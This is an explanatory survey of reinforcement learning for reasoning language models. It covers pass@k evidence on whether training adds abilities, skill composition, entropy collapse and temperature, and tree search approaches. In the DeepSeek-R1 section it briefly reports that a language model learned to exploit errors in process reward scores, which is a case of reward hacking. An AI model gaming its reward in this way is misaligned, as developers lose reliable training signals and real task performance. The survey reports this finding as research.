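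| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, the model became four times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 3 percentage points. On the new problems, this share fell by about 5 percentage points, or about 40 problems.

Even their own data doesn't always show a decline. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark (96.4–97.4%, compared with 96.2%). The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored slightly higher on both sets of competition problems. These gains, like some of the declines, are small enough to be due to chance.

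On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This check used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. In their slides, they report a preliminary test in which the pattern also held for Magistral Medium, a far stronger model.

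By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did better than its base model at every k. The small model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but reinforcement learning on its own answers had not taught it to.

### Gains and losses after long training

These training runs may have been too short. Liu and colleagues developed ProRL, a method for much longer runs. It uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version. The team argues that base models catch up with the trained models only in areas where the base models were already strong, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere.

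By the formula for the best policy, a first round of training at β = 0.1 could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 2.2%. If the resulting model becomes the new reference model, a second round at the same β could raise it to 99.8%, as a single round at β = 0.05 would. When the reference model is replaced this way, the penalty slows the model's departure from its pre-training but doesn't limit how far it can go. However, the model still has to find the answer in the first round.

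Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL and several other trained models against their starting models. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers for each problem and counted which model solved it at least once:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
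| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL's imbalance is far too large to be chance, but Phi4's could easily be. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Phi4's 16 gains and 23 losses would occur about a third of the time.

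The ProRL comparison starts from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, not from an ordinary base model. Its training had therefore included many good solutions before its own reinforcement learning began.

ProRL's clearest gains came in puzzles such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The starting model rarely solved these at the first attempt, but its success rate rose steadily with more attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model could already make the individual moves and that training taught it to combine them. In some other tasks, the starting model often failed because it didn't follow the required answer format, so part of the gain there came from better formatting.

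To check whether the training method causes the losses, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model in two ways on the same problems. They then tested it on six benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, it gained 101 problems and lost 50. After reinforcement learning instead, it gained 48 and lost 112. Only supervised fine-tuning supplied solutions that the model might not have found itself.

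### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% within 8,192. At large k, a base model could therefore outscore a trained model that reasons better, because its guesses are more varied.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen proportion of attempts. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes the rare successes that the dispute is about. In the example with ten problems, a 50% threshold would give the base model 0% and the trained model 90%. These scores measure reliability, which nobody doubts that reinforcement learning improves.

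Another remedy is to keep counting rare successes, but only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses this measure and concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes a set of tests. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model wrote at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

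These checks are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern. Guessing is a greater concern in Wu and colleagues' AIME results, which used up to 8,192 attempts. Their starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024, only three more than ProRL.

### Problems just out of reach

Another weakness of the experiments above is that nobody outside the companies that built the base models knows exactly what was in their training data. A trained model might solve a problem because it discovered a method or because it had seen a similar problem before. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all the data themselves. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took between 2 and 10 operations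 to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which also rules out lucky guesses.

They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On the familiar problems with up to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, was less effective.

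Zhang and colleagues think this resolves the dispute. They argue that Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested mathematics and programming, which base models have already trained on heavily, while studies of unfamiliar tasks found large gains. This explains the results on easy benchmarks well, but it fits less well with Yue and colleagues' competition problems. The base model failed to solve a third of these even in 256 attempts, which left plenty of room for improvement, but training didn't reduce that share. The unsolved problems may have been too hard, as the longest ones were for the arithmetic models.

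### Combining skills

A model could also go beyond its pre-training by combining skills it already has in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They broke each solution into smaller calculations and tracked which arrangements of these calculations the model mastered. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements it had not trained on. It learned balanced arrangements, which split the work evenly, before long chains in which each calculation depends on another.

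*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, each practised separately, and tested them on problems that needed both. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) helps to explain the difference. Its problems chain calculations, so that each result feeds into the next. When supervised training had included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had included no chains, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part. Yuan and colleagues had found that models can learn to combine skills even when they start with only the separate skills, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict. The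 results may differ because Yuan's model occasionally chained its skills by chance and the other model never did, but this is a guess.

The choice of problems for reinforcement learning matters too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary maths problems in pairs, so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second. It then tested models on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
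|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models trained on pairs did much better on chains longer than any they had practised. These figures measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the other models could have solved the same chains with more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practising the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks, and recommends training on complete multi-step tasks.

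### Changing the pre-training

If pre-training determines what a model can find, changing the pre-training data should change what reinforcement learning can achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested this with word problems that had the same arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pre-training, one setting appeared in problems of every length, while the other appeared only in a small number of two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

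When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model never learned to solve longer problems in that setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model needed some familiarity with the rare setting, but not examples of long problems in it.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary text. Reinforcement learning helped their 1-billion-parameter model less on competition problems than on grade-school ones, so they tried two changes. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, to the original 50 billion made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters without changing the data improved its results before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain.

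They also found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model is fine-tuned first. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pre-trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning but then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They conclude that the narrowing in earlier studies came from the fine-tuning.

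That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Bansal and colleagues tested only up to k = 32, while some of Yue and colleagues' base models took hundreds of attempts to catch up. Bansal and colleagues' model was also weak at the start, which left more room for improvement. Some runs from the earliest copies of that model failed to improve at all, and the reported figures leave those runs out. A model that has barely begun to solve problems may not find enough successes to learn from.

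Even so, starting reinforcement learning early can work, and the model's pass@k beforehand helped predict its results afterwards. Developers could use pass@k to decide whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning or needs more pre-training on the subject.

### A proof that nobody had written

In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. This counts against a stronger version of the pre-training argument, which holds that a model can't find anything new. The result means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof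 on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

The model can't have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had found one. A system built on a pre-trained model can therefore discover things that people don't know. But answers that the model rarely produces may still take a lot of computation to find.

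It also doesn't show that the model wrote something its pre-training gave a probability of zero. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that reinforcement learning can't reach such answers, but they acknowledge that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so ordinary sampling can in principle produce any text. Probabilities of zero come from other restrictions, such as a rule that excludes unlikely tokens or a limit on length. Yue and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens in their training runs, which made any longer proof impossible.

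Wu and colleagues extend their proof to answers with a tiny but positive probability by putting an upper bound on how much training can multiply that probability. The bound grows exponentially with the answer's length and the number of training steps, so for a fixed starting probability, such as one in a million, it can become too loose to rule anything out. The proof also treats each answer's probability separately, but in a real network, training on one answer changes the probabilities of others.

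Even a routine answer can have a tiny probability, so a tiny probability isn't a sign of originality. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 90%, a particular 1,000-token text has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. The chance of discovering a solution depends on the combined probability of all the texts that would count as correct.

A new proof can combine steps that are each familiar to the model. Suppose the proof needs 100 steps and the model finds each one in 10% of its attempts. Writing the whole proof in one attempt would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. If the system could recognise each correct step and save it, about 1,000 attempts at single steps would be enough. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof, so a real search would take longer. A run of several days gives a system time to make many attempts and build on earlier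 results.

The proof is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because the model, the system around it and the length of the run may all have contributed. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the base model the same system and computing time, which outsiders can't do with a model that isn't public.

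## Temperature and the loss of variety when language models are trained by reinforcement

Pre-training determines which answers a language model is likely to produce at first, and reinforcement learning usually makes it produce fewer different ones. Researchers call an early, steep fall in the model's entropy "entropy collapse". Sampling at a higher fixed temperature during training, the obvious remedy, mostly changes how fast entropy falls.

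### How one answer crowds out the others

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, with average rewards of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The difference between an answer's reward and the model's average reward is called its advantage. On average, training changes an answer's logit by

step size × probability × advantage

The probability appears in the update because training updates an answer when the model samples it. With the starting probabilities below, the average reward is 0.62. At a step size of 10, A's logit therefore rises by 10 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.9. B's logit falls by only 0.06, but B still loses much of its probability to A.

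| Round | A | B | C | Average reward | Entropy (bits) | Chance of B in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.62 | 1.49 | 94% |
| 1 | 77% | 18% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.96 | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 55% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.47 | 40% |
| 4 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 31% |

If rewards are fixed, settling on A is correct. In a real model, B might come to earn more reward than A with practice, but the model tries B less often each round.

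The learning signal also weakens, because GRPO relies on differences between the rewards within a group. A model that writes nearly the same answer eight times therefore learns little, whether that answer is right or wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g for a group of g answers, each correct with probability p. For groups of eight, this is 0.22 when half the answers are correct, but only 0.009 when 1% or 99% are.

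Not every update narrows the distribution. For a small step, the change in entropy is approximately

−Cov(ln p, Δz)

where Δz is the change in an answer's logit and the covariance is over the model's own answers. Entropy falls when answers that were already likely gain the most. It rises when training rewards rare answers, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also explains. If C had the highest reward in the example and A the lowest, entropy would rise at first. It usually falls in practice because a model's likely answers tend to be its better ones.

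### Entropy and performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain, Cui and colleagues report. They fitted the relation

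R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance on a benchmark, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. When H is small, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so each unit of entropy lost comes with roughly the same gain in performance. The gains end at R = b − a, when no entropy is left.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recorded a collapse on a much smaller budget. As a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to answer questions with a search engine, its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. As the answers in each group became alike, their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled, but the run still looked healthy because nothing crashed. This was a single run, and Verma's plot interpolates between the logged values.

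The correlation between entropy and performance doesn't establish that a model trades one for the other, as Cui and colleagues describe it, or that running out of entropy is the bottleneck. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by accuracy did not follow their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems with greedy decoding, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues from theory that an algorithm can keep entropy up while rewards improve if it selects which updates to apply. The fitted curve seems to describe ordinary training, and other algorithms need not follow it.

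### The few tokens where answers branch

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at over half of the positions, which means the next token was almost certain. Only 20% of positions had entropy above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693 in the same natural-log units).

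The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. The nearly certain ones completed words, formulas or pieces of code. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens forks, and tested them by setting their temperature separately. Raising the temperature at the forks worked much better than raising it at the other tokens, where it could produce nonsense. Lowering it at the forks did more harm than lowering it elsewhere.

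They then trained models by updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which updated on every token. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only half a point. Training on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

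Pre-training largely determines where a model is most uncertain about the next token. After 1,360 steps of reinforcement learning, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the base model. The training mainly changed how uncertain the model was at positions where entropy was already high.

### Training at a higher temperature

In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), training worked worse at a lower temperature. A run at τ = 0.6 either started with very low entropy or lost nearly all of it within about 100 steps, and then stagnated. A run at τ = 1.0 learned faster early on and kept more room for improvement, but its entropy eventually fell too.

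*SCOPE-RL* (2025) varied the temperature in ordinary GRPO. The curves shifted slightly, but entropy declined steadily at every setting. Separate experiments with correct and incorrect answers suggest that a high temperature has two effects that partly cancel. At high temperatures, training on correct answers raised entropy, while training on incorrect ones made it fall faster. Correct answers sampled at a high temperature include some unlikely ones, and rewarding these spreads the distribution out. Many of the incorrect answers are also unlikely, and penalizing them removes alternatives.

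Raising the temperature whenever entropy falls can keep entropy from collapsing. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tried this with evolution strategies, a training method that tests random changes to a model's weights. The adjustment prevented the collapse but did not significantly improve performance. The experiment shows that a model can produce varied answers without finding better ones, though ordinary policy-gradient training might respond differently.

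### Same destination, different speed

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that temperature changes how fast a simplified model collapses, but not whether it does. The paper studies test-time reinforcement learning, which has no correct labels and instead rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own answers. Collapse is especially likely in this setting because the reward favours whatever the model already prefers.

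The proof assumes that training uses the same temperature to sample answers and to calculate their log-probabilities. Sampling then depends only on the scaled logits z/τ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is 1/τ times the gradient with respect to z/τ. The resulting change in z is divided by τ to get the change in z/τ, which adds a second factor of 1/τ. The sampling distribution therefore follows the same path as at τ = 1, but 1/τ² times as fast. For example, setting τ = 2 makes it move a quarter as fast. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales gradients, so only one factor of 1/τ remains.

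The argument compares runs that start from the same sampling distribution. If two runs start from the same model instead, the one with the higher temperature begins with a flatter distribution, but the answers rank in the same order by probability. Hwang and Hwang checked such cases in 64 simulations at temperatures from 0.6 to 2, including some where the two temperatures differed. In 62 of them, the policy collapsed onto the same answer.

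In one comparison, the policy took 950 steps at τ = 1 to put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer, but only 100 steps at τ = 2. The hotter run got there sooner despite its slower speed because Hwang and Hwang measured the 99.9% at a temperature of 1 in both runs. With two answers, 99.9% at τ = 1 corresponds to about 97% at τ = 2, so the hotter run only had to reach about 97% at its own temperature. The last stretch is also slow, because a nearly certain policy rarely samples an alternative to compare. A model trained at a high temperature can therefore look varied during training and still be more collapsed when used at an ordinary temperature.

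The proof treats one question at a time, gives every answer its own logit, and uses exact average updates. The temperature argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so under these assumptions it also covers answers that a program checks. But exact updates give some credit even to an answer with a probability of one in a million, which a real group of eight sampled answers would almost never contain. In real training, a higher temperature could therefore turn up a good answer that the model would otherwise miss. Training a real model on one question also changes its answers to others.

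### What an entropy bonus changes

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being spread out. In Hwang and Hwang's model, it adds

−c · (ln p(i) − average of ln p)

to the rate at which answer i's logit changes, where c is the strength of the bonus. As an answer's probability approaches zero, this upward push grows without limit, so the answer never disappears. For majority rewards, large groups and one standard form of the update, the leading answer among n ends with a share of

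exp(1/c) / (exp(1/c) + n − 1)

With ten possible answers, this is 99.96% at c = 0.1, 94% at c = 0.2 and 45% at c = 0.5. Unlike temperature, the bonus therefore changes where training ends. But it treats all answers alike and preserves their order, so it can't correct a majority answer that is wrong.

A suitable strength is hard to find. In two further runs with fixed bonuses, Verma found that entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too weak and that the model produced noise when it was too strong. No constant worked throughout training because the pressure toward collapse changed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an alternative that adjusts the strength automatically to keep entropy above a threshold, such as the model's entropy before training.

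Wang and colleagues point out that a uniform bonus also adds uncertainty in the middle of words and formulas, where the model should be certain. Too much entropy can also end a run early. In an experiment in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), discarding more of the updates that lowered entropy made entropy grow faster, and the reward collapsed after about 150 steps.

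More selective methods change particular updates. GRPO normally limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, for example from 1% to 1.2%. A method called clip-higher loosens this upper limit, to 1.28% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. Cui and colleagues instead restrict the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their guide to using these methods in the training library verl, gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

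| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once entropy had levelled off with GRPO, entropy with KL-Cov stayed more than ten times as high. Clip-Cov produced Verma's only stable run, in which entropy settled slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

It doesn't always work, however. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit without reaching a conclusion. Most groups then contained only failures, and the model did not recover.

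### Several temperatures in one training run

Varying the temperature helps training more than raising it for every answer. In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample some answers to each question at a low temperature and the rest at a high one. They compare each answer's reward with the average for the whole group, but update the model only on the high-temperature answers.

For example, suppose a group contains four low-temperature answers, one of them correct, and four high-temperature answers, three of them correct. The group's average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and each incorrect one has −1. The advantages of the high-temperature answers add up to 2, so the update favours those answers overall. If the success rates were reversed, the total would be −2. TGRL also gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities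 change most between the two temperatures.

| Model and test | TGRL | Best baseline | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, mathematics average | 69.4% | 68.0% (DAPO) | 67.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, mathematics average | 70.2% | 68.6% (DAPO) | 66.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench pass@16 | 62.1% | 57.7% (PPO and Dr. GRPO) | 55.1% |

All the baselines are other reinforcement learning algorithms. TGRL also raised success rates by 6.3% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and by 4.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It reached the same accuracy as strong baselines up to 36% faster without sampling more answers, though it wasn't best on every benchmark. Orly and colleagues found that mixing temperatures brings only modest gains when a finished model makes repeated attempts. In training, the low-temperature answers also show whether the extra randomness helped.

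Another approach is to change the temperature within each answer. *Let it Calm* (2025) introduced exploratory annealed decoding, or EAD, which sets the temperature of token t to

τ(t) = max(1 + τ_max − exp(t/d), τ_min)

where d controls the speed of cooling. With a maximum of 1.2, a minimum of 0.1 and d = 1,000, the temperature reaches 1 after about 180 tokens and its minimum after about 740. Since the sampled answers no longer come from the distribution that training optimises, the method reweights them to correct for the difference, and caps the weights to keep training stable.

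*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) explains that exploring early helps because the first tokens of an answer often determine the approach that the rest follow. In a test on multiple-choice questions, entropy fell as answers got longer, and branching into several continuations early gave a more accurate majority vote than branching late.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, let the model learn its own schedule. Their method, IntroLLM, adds a small network that reads the model's internal state at each token. It decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, to what value, and training rewards these decisions by the same final result as the answer. They compared it with EAD and with GRPO at three fixed temperatures:

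| Training method | 1.7 billion, one attempt | 1.7 billion, pass@8 | 4 billion, one attempt | 4 billion, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, τ = 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, τ = 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, τ = 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| EAD | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

EAD improved on GRPO at τ = 1.0, but was almost indistinguishable from GRPO at a constant 1.2. IntroLLM gained about one point over both on single attempts. It led by five points in pass@8 with the larger model, but two of the three benchmarks in that average are small. On those two, IntroLLM solved two more problems out of 30 and three more out of 40 than GRPO at τ = 1.0.

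IntroLLM's learned temperatures fit Wang and colleagues' account of forks because they were higher in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower in calculations and final answers.

### Sampling from a model after training

Once training has narrowed a model's distribution, raising the temperature is a poor way to widen it. Suppose a base model gives two good continuations probabilities of 60% and 30%, and training changes these to 99% and 0.9%. At τ = 1.5, the first is still sampled about 23 times as often as the second. Restoring the original two-to-one ratio requires a temperature of about 6.8. At that temperature, a junk token that had a probability of one in a million after training becomes about an eighth as likely as the best token, and a vocabulary can contain thousands of such tokens.

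Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* that a Qwen3 reasoning model typically gave its most likely token more than 90% of the probability, and its top two together more than 99%. They also sampled from several models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Raising the temperature increased pass@k for the ordinary instruction-following version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but reduced it for the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning.

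The two versions may differ in other ways, and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, still benefited from higher temperatures. Tan and colleagues left out temperatures above 0.6 because they could cause endless repetition. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) also found that six of its thirteen models broke down between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3, with answers that ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion.

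*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo, an open model, needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. Even at that temperature, the model's distribution still differed from that of the text.

Tan and colleagues found more uncertainty inside the reasoning models than in their output. One can calculate next-token probabilities from a language model's intermediate layers as well as its last. The entropy of these probabilities stayed relatively high in the middle layers and dropped sharply near the end. Their method, latent exploration decoding, keeps only the last layer's most likely tokens, combines their probabilities across several late layers, and samples from the combination with the highest entropy. When the last layer is confident, the method samples normally.

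Unlike temperature, this method can change the order of the candidates. Without further training, it raised average accuracy by 0.61 percentage points on single attempts and by 1.03 points with 16 attempts. Some of the lost variety therefore seems to remain in the trained models, but the method recovers only a little of it.

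## Exploration bonuses and tree search for language models

Visit counts steer the Go programs' tree search toward moves it has neglected, but raising a language model's temperature doesn't steer it toward neglected answers. Tree search has had mixed success with text, so researchers have also developed exploration bonuses that don't need a tree. One common way of deriving these bonuses either produces no exploration or favours answers that are already likely.

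### What Go supplies and text lacks

Tree search works in Go because a position has at most a few hundred legal moves, a program can simulate each one exactly, and every finished game has a reliable result. The search also returns to the same positions often enough for visit counts to be informative.

Text has an exact simulator in a narrow sense. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out, choosing a token adds it to the text, which exactly determines the next state. For some tasks, a program can also reliably check the final answer, but it usually can't evaluate a half-finished argument.

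At most positions only a few tokens are likely, so the number of possible tokens is a smaller problem than how rarely passages repeat. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% at every position, two samples of a 100-token passage will be identical about once in a billion tries. Almost every passage therefore has a visit count of one, and a bonus for low counts would reward the model for rewording the same idea.

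A tree search can branch on whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. Its designers then have to decide where a step ends and when two differently worded steps count as the same. The designers of a Go program don't have to decide this, because the rules of Go define each move.

### DeepSeek-R1's attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, describes a failed attempt to copy AlphaGo's approach. The developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a tree search could treat each step as a move. A pre-trained value model guided the search to answers. The developers then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, hoping that each would improve the other.

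They report that the space of possible texts was so large that they had to limit how many times the search could extend each node, and the model then got stuck on solutions that were only locally best. The value model, which guided every step of the search, was also hard to train. If it misjudges steps, the search produces worse answers, and the next round of training has worse data.

The same team also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step. They found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and the language model learned to exploit errors in the scores. They dropped both methods and trained DeepSeek-R1 on the correctness of its final answers.

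The report gives no figures for the tree search. The developers say their failure doesn't rule the method out. They found that the search can improve a finished model's answers when a good value model is available, but they had difficulty using it to improve the model itself, the way AlphaGo Zero used its search.

Later work had more success with search during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reached an average accuracy of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, then the best result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training, and the paper concludes that broader search can often achieve more than longer training.

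### What a search teaches

Eric Jang, who compared the learning signals of AlphaGo and language models on the Dwarkesh Podcast, also doubts that PUCT will transfer directly to text, because a language model almost never generates the same continuation twice.

AlphaGo Zero gets much more learning signal from each game than a language model gets from each answer. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens for a single right-or-wrong result, which carries at most one bit of information. A 200-move game of Go gives AlphaGo Zero's network 200 sets of visit shares to learn from, as well as the result.

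The podcast's description calls the move suggested by the search "strictly better". This is too strong, since a search with few simulations or wrong evaluations can do worse than the network alone. But the comparison explains why DeepSeek's value model mattered so much, because a network can only learn something useful from the search at every step if something can judge the steps.

Formal proofs are more like Go in this respect. The proof checker Lean can determine exactly whether a step is valid and what remains to be proved, and different attempts can reach the same remaining goal. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses these properties to apply AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to proofs.

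### PUCT over whole solutions

Another way to make counts meaningful is to treat each complete solution as a position. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which takes this approach. The model starts from an earlier solution, such as a program, and writes a new version. The system scores the new version, stores it and chooses which solution to extend next. It also trains the model on these attempts, so the model improves at this one problem as it works.

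To choose the next starting point, the system picks the stored solution with the highest

Q + c · P · √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of times the system has extended the solution or its descendants, and T is the total number of extensions. The rule has the same form as AlphaGo's, but two of its parts have a different meaning.

Q is the best score among the solutions written from this starting point, whereas AlphaGo uses the average. Using the best score makes sense here because a researcher can discard the failed programs and keep the one that works, while a Go player can't avoid the opponent's best reply.

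The prior P depends on the solution's rank by score instead of a policy network's prediction. With 100 stored solutions, the best has a prior of about 2%, one in the middle about 1%, and the worst 0.02%. The search therefore selects even a mediocre solution fairly soon.

The training also favours the best result over the average. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1.00 and 1.05, and only the last beats the previous record. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76, so the second attempt would get almost as much credit as the third. TTT-Discover weights each attempt by exp(bR), where R is its score and b controls the emphasis on the best. With b = 100, the advantages are −1, −0.98 and 1.98, so only the third attempt has a positive advantage. In practice, the method adjusts b for each starting point, because too large a value makes early training unstable.

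Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 50 training steps of 512 attempts each. A run cost about $500.

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | 2,198 μs |
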